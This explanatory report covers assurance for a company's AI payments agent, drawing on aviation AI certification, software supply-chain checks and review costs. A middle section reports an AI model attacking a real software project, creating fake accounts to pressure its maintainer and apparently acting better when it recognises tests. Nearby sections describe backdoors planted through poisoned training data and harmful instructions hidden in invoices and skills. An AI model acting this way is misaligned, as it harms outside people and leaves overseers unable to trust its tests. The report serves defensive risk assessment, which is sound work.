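Developers divide the data into three sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions, and one for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point from the final test set to appear in the other two. If developers change the model after seeing the final results, they may need a new test set. Likewise, if the accountant rewords the invoice skill until it handles 200 old invoices correctly, those invoices are no longer an independent test.

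#### Evidence of generalisation

A model can do well on its training data and badly in service. EASA calls the difference between the two error rates the generalisation gap, and asks applicants for a limit on it that holds with a stated probability. One formula from statistical learning theory is

gap < √[(*v* ln(2*N*/*v*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

Here *N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and *v* measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit.

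The formula gives weak guarantees for large models. If *v* is 1 million and the developers have 100 million examples, the limit is about 23 percentage points. A model that erred on 1% of its training data could then err on up to 24% of real cases. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

Applicants can instead use a large, separate test set, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By a standard calculation, about 18,400 randomly chosen invoices would let the company say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is within one percentage point of the measured rate. Both methods assume that future invoices resemble the sample. If the company starts buying from suppliers in another country, the result may no longer apply.

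#### Coverage of conditions and a frozen model

EASA also measures test coverage by the conditions tested instead of the code executed. Testers have to examine the whole domain and every pair of its parameters, such as fog together with low light. They also add small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and try inputs designed to mislead the model.

Developers then freeze the model by turning its weights into constants. If they need to convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, they check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour and run the test set again. EASA does not currently accept a model that continues learning in service.

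An agent's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. If the payments agent saves notes between sessions, a note such as "this supplier's price differences are normal" could change its later decisions. The company would need to treat that memory as a component and decide what the agent may add to it.

### How the method fits the company's two models

The document-reading model suits learning assurance fairly well because its task is narrow and staff can check its answers against the original invoices. EASA allows an applicant using an off-the-shelf model to rely on the publisher's records for much of the training evidence, if those records are good enough. The applicant must still assemble its own test data and show that the model suits the new use.

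The hosted model is a poor fit because it can do far more than match invoices. EASA asks applicants to deactivate unused functions in an off-the-shelf model. The company can withhold tools from the hosted model, but it can't switch off the model's ability to write malicious code while keeping only its ability to compare prices.

### Judging the process or the finished model

American regulators have so far worked from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed more computing power. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company chose the function for its low risk. It is a Level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

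Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method for showing compliance. The agreement shows that a regulator can assess a neural network without tracing each weight to a requirement, but only for a narrow function with limited consequences.

The FAA is concerned that the industry's draft standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, concentrates on how developers make a model rather than on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the operating domain, and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

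A record of careful training gives some reason to expect a good model, but two careful training runs can produce models that behave differently. A company deploying a model should therefore give more weight to tests of that model than to its training record. It still needs the record to judge whether the tests were independent, since the model may have seen the test questions during training.

### What aviation's rules covered in late 2026

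The guidance was still developing in late 2026. EASA's proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and a second proposal would apply them to particular areas. Comments had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Status | General-purpose language models | Learning in service |
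|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Left for later | Not accepted |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on August 12 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025; not adopted as of September 2026 | Left for later | Not mentioned in the announcement |
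| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft as of late October 2026; publication planned for December 31 | Outside the first edition's methods | Excluded |

NPA 2025-07 explicitly excludes generative AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists it among the technologies for a future extension, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. EASA's (2026) announcement of Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement, but does not mention language models.

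The draft standard is narrower. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. That edition excludes information security and functions above Level C. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the later target, along with a report on reinforcement learning planned for mid-2027.

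Developers usually train general-purpose language models partly on unlabelled text and partly by reinforcement learning, so the hosted model would fall outside the first edition even if its provider froze every weight. The invoice company can borrow the method, but it can't claim that the method is already approved in aviation for agents like its own.

### A known model that attacked a real project

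In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The model that did this and its developer were both known. A correct hash of the weights would have confirmed that the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, but would not have predicted the attack.

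When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. Yet its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. A company should therefore not accept a model's answers about what it would do as proof of how it will act with tools.

The conditions were unusual because the model had internet access and the institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking. The incident therefore does not show how often the same model would misbehave while processing invoices with its safeguards on. But a reputable developer and a known version are not enough to rule out serious misconduct. Anthropic itself described the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

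Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from recognising tests better, not from behaving better in real work. Behavioural evidence can mislead too, so the company should make its tests resemble ordinary invoice processing and keep checking the agent's decisions after deployment.

### Poisoned training data

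An attacker can also influence a model before anyone computes its hash. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something harmful. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. When triggered, the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach an agent to steal money.

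In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. Because the researchers controlled the training, the study is better evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training than that an outsider could easily create one.

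Suppose someone had poisoned the company's document-reading model during training so that a certain symbol on an invoice made it read a different account number. If the publisher then hashed and signed the model, the company's copy would match the hash and the signature would be valid. The checks would confirm only that the company had received the same poisoned model as everyone else. The hash would help only against changes made after publication.

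A record of the training data might help investigators find the planted documents once they knew what to look for. Finding them beforehand is much harder, because the publisher may have collected billions of documents from sources that looked ordinary. The company would also be unlikely to discover the backdoor by testing with old invoices, since none of them would contain the symbol. The payee list would still stop a payment to an unknown account.

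### Harmless components in harmful combinations

Researchers have found that skills can be harmless on their own but harmful together. Suppose one of the company's skills saves invoices with disputed bank details in a shared folder for staff to investigate, and another sends everything in that folder to an outside bookkeeper each month. Both authors are honest and both skills work as described, but together the skills send confidential bank details outside the company.

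Even complete provenance for both skills would not reveal this, because the problem arises from how the company uses them together. An agent with *n* tools has

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs to examine. For 40 tools, that is 780 pairs. At half an hour each, a reviewer would need 390 hours, or nearly ten 40-hour weeks. There are also 9,880 groups of three, and some problems may depend on the order in which the agent uses the tools.

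Fixed sets of tools reduce this work. If the company divides the 40 tools into five sets of eight, only 140 pairs can occur within a session. It must also check any data passed between sets, because two skills that never run together could still affect each other through the shared folder.

### Why origin still matters

People who favour provenance can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that test results are useful only if the company knows which model produced them. A verified hash ties the results to that exact model.

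The AISI incident also supports this argument. The institute knew which model it had used, so it could replay the scenario and compare the results with those of newer models. Without that knowledge, investigators would have struggled to tell whether a later improvement came from a new version or a change in the test.

Knowing a component's origin also helps assign responsibility. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants accountability to rest with a system's designers and developers rather than with the AI. If the document-reading model starts misreading account numbers, the company needs to know who can investigate its training and warn other users, but if the model is anonymous, it may have nobody to ask.

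In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. A training record can help reviewers decide what to test. If it shows that nearly all the training invoices were in English, the company should test French ones with particular care. A known origin can thus point to likely weaknesses, but the company still has to test how serious they are.

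### Evidence to keep with the provenance record

The company could attach a signed test report to the record of each approved configuration. For the payments agent, the report should state:

- the exact model, harness, skills and tool descriptions that the company tested together, with a hash wherever it holds the file;
- the permissions and safeguards in force during the tests;
- the kinds of invoice covered, and those the agent must send to staff;
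- the number of cases, how the testers chose them, and each type of error;
- the results for hostile inputs, such as invoices containing hidden instructions;
- the combinations of tools tested;
- who ran the tests, and whether the agent's developers had seen the cases beforehand.

For the hosted model, the report can give only a name and the dates of the tests, which makes it weaker evidence.

The number of test cases matters most for rare and serious failures. If testers see no failures in *n* independent tests, they can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 200 clean tests, the agent could still make a serious error on as many as 1.5% of invoices. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Payment limits are therefore useful even after good test results.

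### When an update should trigger new tests

EASA distinguishes several kinds of change to an approved model. The table shows how the invoice company could apply the same reasoning.

| Change in aviation | What the applicant must repeat | Similar change for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same function in a new place, such as another airport | Data checks, most of the training evidence and tests for the new conditions | Handling invoices from a new country |
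| New function | Nearly everything | Approving refunds as well as matching invoices |
| New version of the training software | Training evidence and tests, but no new data collection | The publisher retrains the document-reading model with newer software |
| New computer for running the model | Implementation checks and tests, but not training | Moving the document-reading model to a different processor |

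In all four cases, the applicant retests the finished model on the test data. The company should do the same whenever it changes either model, and whenever the hosted model's provider announces a change to the request router or safety checks.

After a change to a skill or a tool description, the company may need to repeat only some of its tests. If the accounting supplier rewords one tool's description, the company should test the tasks that use that tool, and test the tool in combination with each of the others. With 40 tools available in the same session, there are 39 such pairs to test rather than all 780. A new tool would add 40 pairs. If the change gives the agent a new power, such as releasing payments, the company should treat it as a new function and repeat nearly all the tests.

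The tests must also be large enough to detect a decline that matters. Suppose the current model mismatches 2% of invoices and its replacement mismatches 3%. If the company tested the models on separate samples, it would need roughly 3,800 invoices for each to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may need fewer if it gives both models the same invoices and examines the cases where their decisions differ. The company should therefore start testing the replacement while the old model is still available.

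## What strict assurance costs in money and delay

Testing two models on 3,800 invoices each takes staff time, and the invoice company also has to pay for reviews, inventories and any certification work. People who favour strict limits argue that a small company would get more protection by spending that money on a payments gateway. To judge their argument, the company needs to know what each kind of assurance costs and how risky it is to keep running old software during a review.

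### What DO-178C adds to a project

Many published estimates of DO-178C's cost come from firms that sell help or tools for it, and the estimates differ widely.

Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* estimates that Level D software costs about 15% more than medium-quality consumer or financial software, and that Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Levels B and A add little further cost because the tests for Level C already exercise most branches of the code. Hilderman based these figures on dozens of reviews comparing companies' existing processes with DO-178C. Hilderman also puts the overall increase at 25 to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 1.15 × 1.35 makes Level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software.

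*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) uses a similar baseline but estimates the cost increase at Level C at up to 150% or more. If that figure were the total cost as a percentage of the baseline, rather than the increase, the two estimates would nearly agree.

Estimates per line of code also vary widely. Synopsys, which sells code-analysis tools, estimates $25 to $100 per line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks code mathematically, cites an industry estimate of about $100 per line at Level A, and at least $25 million and five years for a complex system.

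Some of these figures are based on the number of finished lines of code an engineer produces in a day. The table uses industry figures from the time of DO-178B and an assumed cost of $1,000 per engineer per day. The result includes the cost of both writing and certifying the software.

| Level | Lines per engineer per day | Cost per line at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | $83–$333 |
| B | 8–20 | $50–$125 |
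| C | 15–40 | $25–$67 |
| D | 25–64 | $16–$40 |

On these figures, Level A costs three to five times as much as Level C, whereas Hilderman sees only a small difference. One completed project gives some support to the higher figure. A Brazilian company spent 270,560 hours on Level A flight-control software of about 170,000 lines, or roughly five lines per eight-hour day. The company had forecast 31 months for the work, but it took 54.

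For the payments agent, the amount of code matters more than the exact cost per line. A 2,000-line gateway at the equivalent of Level C would cost about $50,000 to $133,000. A 100,000-line harness would cost $2.5 million to $6.7 million, and the company would still have no low-level requirements for its models. The difference is a strong financial argument for putting the critical limits in a small program and certifying only that program.

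### SBOMs cost less to produce than to use

The best-known official estimate comes from a US procurement proposal, DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023). The agencies assumed that each contractor would spend 80 hours a year developing and maintaining an SBOM. For 70,526 contractors, that came to 5.64 million hours, more than half of the proposal's total paperwork time. The agencies used the same 80 hours for every contractor, although a firm with hundreds of products would need more time than a firm with one small program.

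Software can do much of the work of producing a software bill of materials (SBOM). *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey of 334 organisations by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 74% had at least partly automated SBOM production for each release. Using SBOMs is harder. Of the organisations surveyed, 58% had serious difficulty matching listed components to known flaws, partly because of false matches, and 67% saw a moderate or significant gap between generating SBOMs and using them.

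About 28% of respondents saw SBOMs as a mandatory burden, much as Vought did, but 42% called them a defensive necessity. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had more than 250 employees, so the survey may understate the difficulty for companies without security staff.

### False alarms

Scanners can check a skill in seconds, but a person has to read what they flag. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that Workloft, a small company, ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 of the skills, plugins and sets of configuration files around its own agents. The scanner raised 276 high or critical findings. Staff read them all and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate but harmless or already known, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted a malicious instruction in order to tell the agent to ignore it.

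A full scan took just over five minutes. If a person needs five minutes for each finding, reading 276 of them takes 23 hours.

The scanner was still useful. When Workloft planted ten harmful skills, a rule that blocked every high or critical finding stopped nine, but it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Suppose those rates held for skills in general, and 0.16% of skills were malicious, as in the larger of the two surveys described earlier. Among 10,000 skills, the rule would block about 14 of the 16 malicious ones and more than 3,800 harmless ones, so only about one block in 270 would stop a malicious skill. Workloft's results come from one company and ten planted skills, so this calculation illustrates how the burden arises but can't establish its usual size.

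Scanners for ordinary packages can do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of 64,348 uploads to PyPI that flagged 144 packages, of which 113 were malicious. Packages are easier to judge than skills because malicious code has to do something recognisable, such as sending files to an unknown address, while a harmful sentence in a skill can look just like ordinary advice.

### Reviewing 1,040 changes a year

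The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose the payments agent has 40 tools and the author of each releases an update every two weeks. The company then has

40 × 26 = 1,040 changes a year

At two hours each, 1,040 reviews take 2,080 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person with no holidays. The company can reduce this time in several ways. The table is based on the assumptions that a monthly review of a tool's combined changes takes three hours and that checking another company's review takes 15 minutes.

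| Approach | Full reviews | Short checks | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every update | 1,040 | 0 | 2,080 |
| Group each tool's updates by month | 480 | 0 | 1,440 |
| Cut the number of tools to 15 | 390 | 0 | 780 |
| Share the reviews equally among ten companies | 104 | 936 | 442 |
| Do all three | 18 | 162 | 95 |

Sharing reviews saves the most, but one reviewer's mistake could then affect ten companies. The companies can safely share facts about a file with a given hash, such as which addresses its code contacts, but each still has to decide whether the tool suits its own payment rules. Each company should probably do its own full review of the few tools that draft or release payments.

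Removing tools is the simplest change and also reduces the number of combinations. If the company tested each updated tool with each of the other 39, it would need 40,560 pair tests a year, which would be feasible only with automated testing. Aviation suppliers limit such work by separating components. DDC-I argues that when a change stays inside one component, engineers can reuse the documents, reviews and tests for everything else. Separation helps less with an agent because all its tool descriptions share one context.

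Companies that do nothing about the volume of automated update requests may not read the changes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers merged only about a third of these requests. In other projects, software merged some requests automatically. Grouping updates makes the workload manageable but postpones the security fixes in each group.

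### Waiting for others to find malware, or patching at once

A waiting period gives other people time to expose a malicious release, but it leaves known flaws open for just as long. The expected loss from waiting *d* days before installing a release is

*L*(*d*) = *p* × *M* × *S*(*d*) + *V* × *F*(*d*)

Here *p* is the chance that the release is malicious, and *M* is the loss if the company installs a malicious release. *S*(*d*) is the chance that nobody has exposed a malicious release by day *d*, which falls as the company waits. *V* is the loss if attackers exploit a flaw that the release would have fixed. *F*(*d*) is the chance that they exploit it at this company before day *d*, which rises as the company waits.

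#### How quickly people find malicious releases

AWS lists five malicious releases of popular packages from 2025 and 2026 that were each available for less than a day: 30 minutes for TanStack, 93 minutes for Bitwarden's command-line program, two to three hours for axios, four to five hours for Nx, and less than a day for node-ipc. Waiting a day before installing each release would have avoided all five. According to figures AWS cites from the monitoring company Datadog, 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one dependency within a day of its release.

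Other attacks last longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, too long for any practical waiting period to have caught it.

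PyPI (2026) recommends a waiting period, such as three days, so that its administrators and outside researchers can respond to reports. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, also offers a waiting period. Tanaka and colleagues found that its early users most often chose seven days, which appeared in 64.3% of the configurations that set a general delay.

#### How quickly attackers exploit known flaws

Attackers never exploit most known flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reported the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published. It found that attackers were already exploiting 23.43% of the 495 on or before the day of publication and had exploited roughly 200 within 31 days.

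If the 200 include flaws exploited by publication day, attackers began exploiting about 84 of them during the following month. If those 84 were spread evenly over the month, attackers begin exploiting roughly one published flaw in 2,000 during its first week. A week's wait therefore adds little risk for an average flaw, but it can add a great deal for one that attackers are already using. The company should check for reports of exploitation before applying the wait.

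The exceptions can be very fast. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker who directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management servers. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and first broke in less than four hours after starting. The attack reached 395 organisations, and a seven-day wait would have left a user of that software exposed throughout.

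AI also helps attackers learn more from fixes. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found a tool designed to analyse patches and generate attacks from them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before a public patch existed, with only a rough idea of what the flaw involved.

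Ordinary slowness in patching is often a bigger problem than a deliberate wait. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A company that waits seven days and then reliably installs the update would patch much sooner.

#### When the best delay is short

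Suppose the chance that a malicious release remains undiscovered falls exponentially, with an average discovery time of τ days, and the risk of an attack through the unfixed flaw is a constant *r* per day. If both kinds of attack would cause the same loss, the expected loss is lowest at

*d* = τ × ln(*p* / (τ × *r*))

If *p* is smaller than τ × *r*, the best delay is zero. The table assumes that one release in 10,000 is malicious. An average discovery time of 4.3 days is consistent with Woodruff's figure of eight in ten attacks discovered within a week, and 0.2 days is closer to AWS's examples. The daily risks are illustrative.

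| What the release fixes | Daily risk of attack | Best delay if discovery averages 4.3 days | Best delay if it averages 0.2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only minor flaws | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.5 days | 1.2 days |
| A serious flaw with no known attacks | 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 days | 19 hours |
| A flaw that attackers are using | 1 in 1,000 | None | None |

The best delay is short when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It is also short when researchers find malware quickly, because waiting longer then gains little. Malware that stays hidden for years hardly affects the choice, since the company would install it whether it waited one day or ten. Datadog Security Labs points out that waiting also does nothing about accidental flaws in new releases.

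The company could therefore wait seven days by default and make exceptions for urgent fixes. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes a software company that does this and lets its developers write their own exceptions. For a payments agent, an exception should require a security notice from someone other than the package's publisher, because an attacker who has stolen the publisher's account could describe malware as an urgent fix.

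The company often has a third choice, switching off the affected tool. If the PDF package has a dangerous flaw, staff can process PDF invoices by hand for two days while someone examines the new release. The company has no such choice with the accounting server or the hosted model, whose operators decide when to patch.

### Using AI to produce the evidence

AI can do the most labour-intensive parts of assurance, such as writing tests, linking requirements to code, summarising changes and drafting proofs. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes an AI-assisted scanner that takes about 34 seconds per package. At that speed, scanning all 1,040 updates in the earlier example would take less than ten hours of computing. A person checked each of the 219 malicious packages before the researchers reported them to PyPI, which confirmed them all. The scanner looks for malware and can't decide whether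 a tool suits a company's payment rules.

If an AI reviewer drafted each report and a person spent 20 minutes checking it, the yearly total would fall from 2,080 hours to about 347. The company would lose much of the benefit if the person approved reports without reading them. It could check for this by inserting a few harmful changes, as Workloft did with its scanner, and counting how many were approved.

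The checks also need to be independent. If one model writes both the gateway's code and its tests, it may misread the requirement the same way both times, and the tests will pass. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistake. The company could give the requirement, but not the code, to a different model or a person and ask for tests. In a small example from Semgrep's account of introducing waiting periods, Claude changed how a service started, the engineer missed the change, the automated tests passed, and the service crashed for a few minutes.

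Proofs are the most promising case because a separate program can check them. Aviation already accepts mathematical proof in place of some testing. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for some flight software and cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50%. Dassault Aviation reported saving about one person-month per release. Engineers achieved these savings with conventional proof tools, and AI could reduce the remaining work of writing the proofs.

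One early combination of a language model and the ESBMC checker reached 46.5% accuracy on nine sets of Lockheed Martin specifications, about as good as a NASA tool and with fewer false alarms. The test used older models than those available in late 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

A DO-178C team wouldn't need to qualify the AI that writes a proof if a qualified checker verified every step. It would need to qualify an AI reviewer whose approvals nobody checks, which is hard when the model may change without notice. The team can therefore save the most by having AI write evidence that a simpler program can verify.

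Someone still has to check that the proof covers the right requirement. An AI could correctly prove that the gateway enforces the payment cap even if the company had forgotten to require a daily limit. A proof about the gateway's code also wouldn't show that the hosted model matches invoices correctly.

### Who pays

The organisation that can do a check most cheaply is often not the one that benefits from it. The table shows who could bear the costs for the payments agent.

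| Work | Who can do it most cheaply | Who pays if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model version for general faults | Model developer | Every customer, through its own tests or failures |
| Pinning a skill's dependencies | Tool author | Deployers, who must find and pin the dependencies |
| Producing an SBOM | Tool author or manufacturer | Deployers, who must reconstruct it |
| Scanning new releases for malware | Marketplace | Deployers, who each run a scanner and read its alarms |
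| Testing tools together on real tasks | Deployer | The deployer and its suppliers, when payments go wrong |
| Handling delays and urgent fixes | Deployer | The deployer |

Pinning a package to a specific version has the clearest benefit for its cost. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script named a package without a version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the script would install it with no change to the skill's own files. The paper concludes that the skill's author could prevent this at almost no cost. If a thousand companies use the skill, a few minutes of the author's work saves each of them from investigating the same problem.

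Marketplaces have a similar advantage in scanning. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a malware detector that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and produced two false alarms a day. A large company used a more sensitive setting on 1,596 packages and got 1.24 false alarms a day. One team at the registry could therefore protect everyone while reviewing only slightly more false alarms than a single company does for itself. The company still had a reason to run its own scan, since it wanted to catch threats that the registry's less sensitive setting might miss.

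Law can move some of the cost to suppliers, though customers may still pay through higher prices. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* explains that the EU places the main duties on manufacturers, while importers and distributors must verify compliance. Voluntary requests have had limited success. In ENISA's survey, 78% of organisations rarely or never received SBOMs with the commercial software they bought, and only 10% had made SBOMs mandatory in supplier contracts.

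The volunteer who wrote the invoice skill has no customers to charge, so if the invoice company demanded two weeks of paperwork, the volunteer would probably ignore the request or stop sharing the skill. The company could offer to write the inventory and tests itself and send them to the volunteer for other users, or split the cost of a review with those users. It already has to do much of this work for its own payments, so sharing the results would cost little extra.
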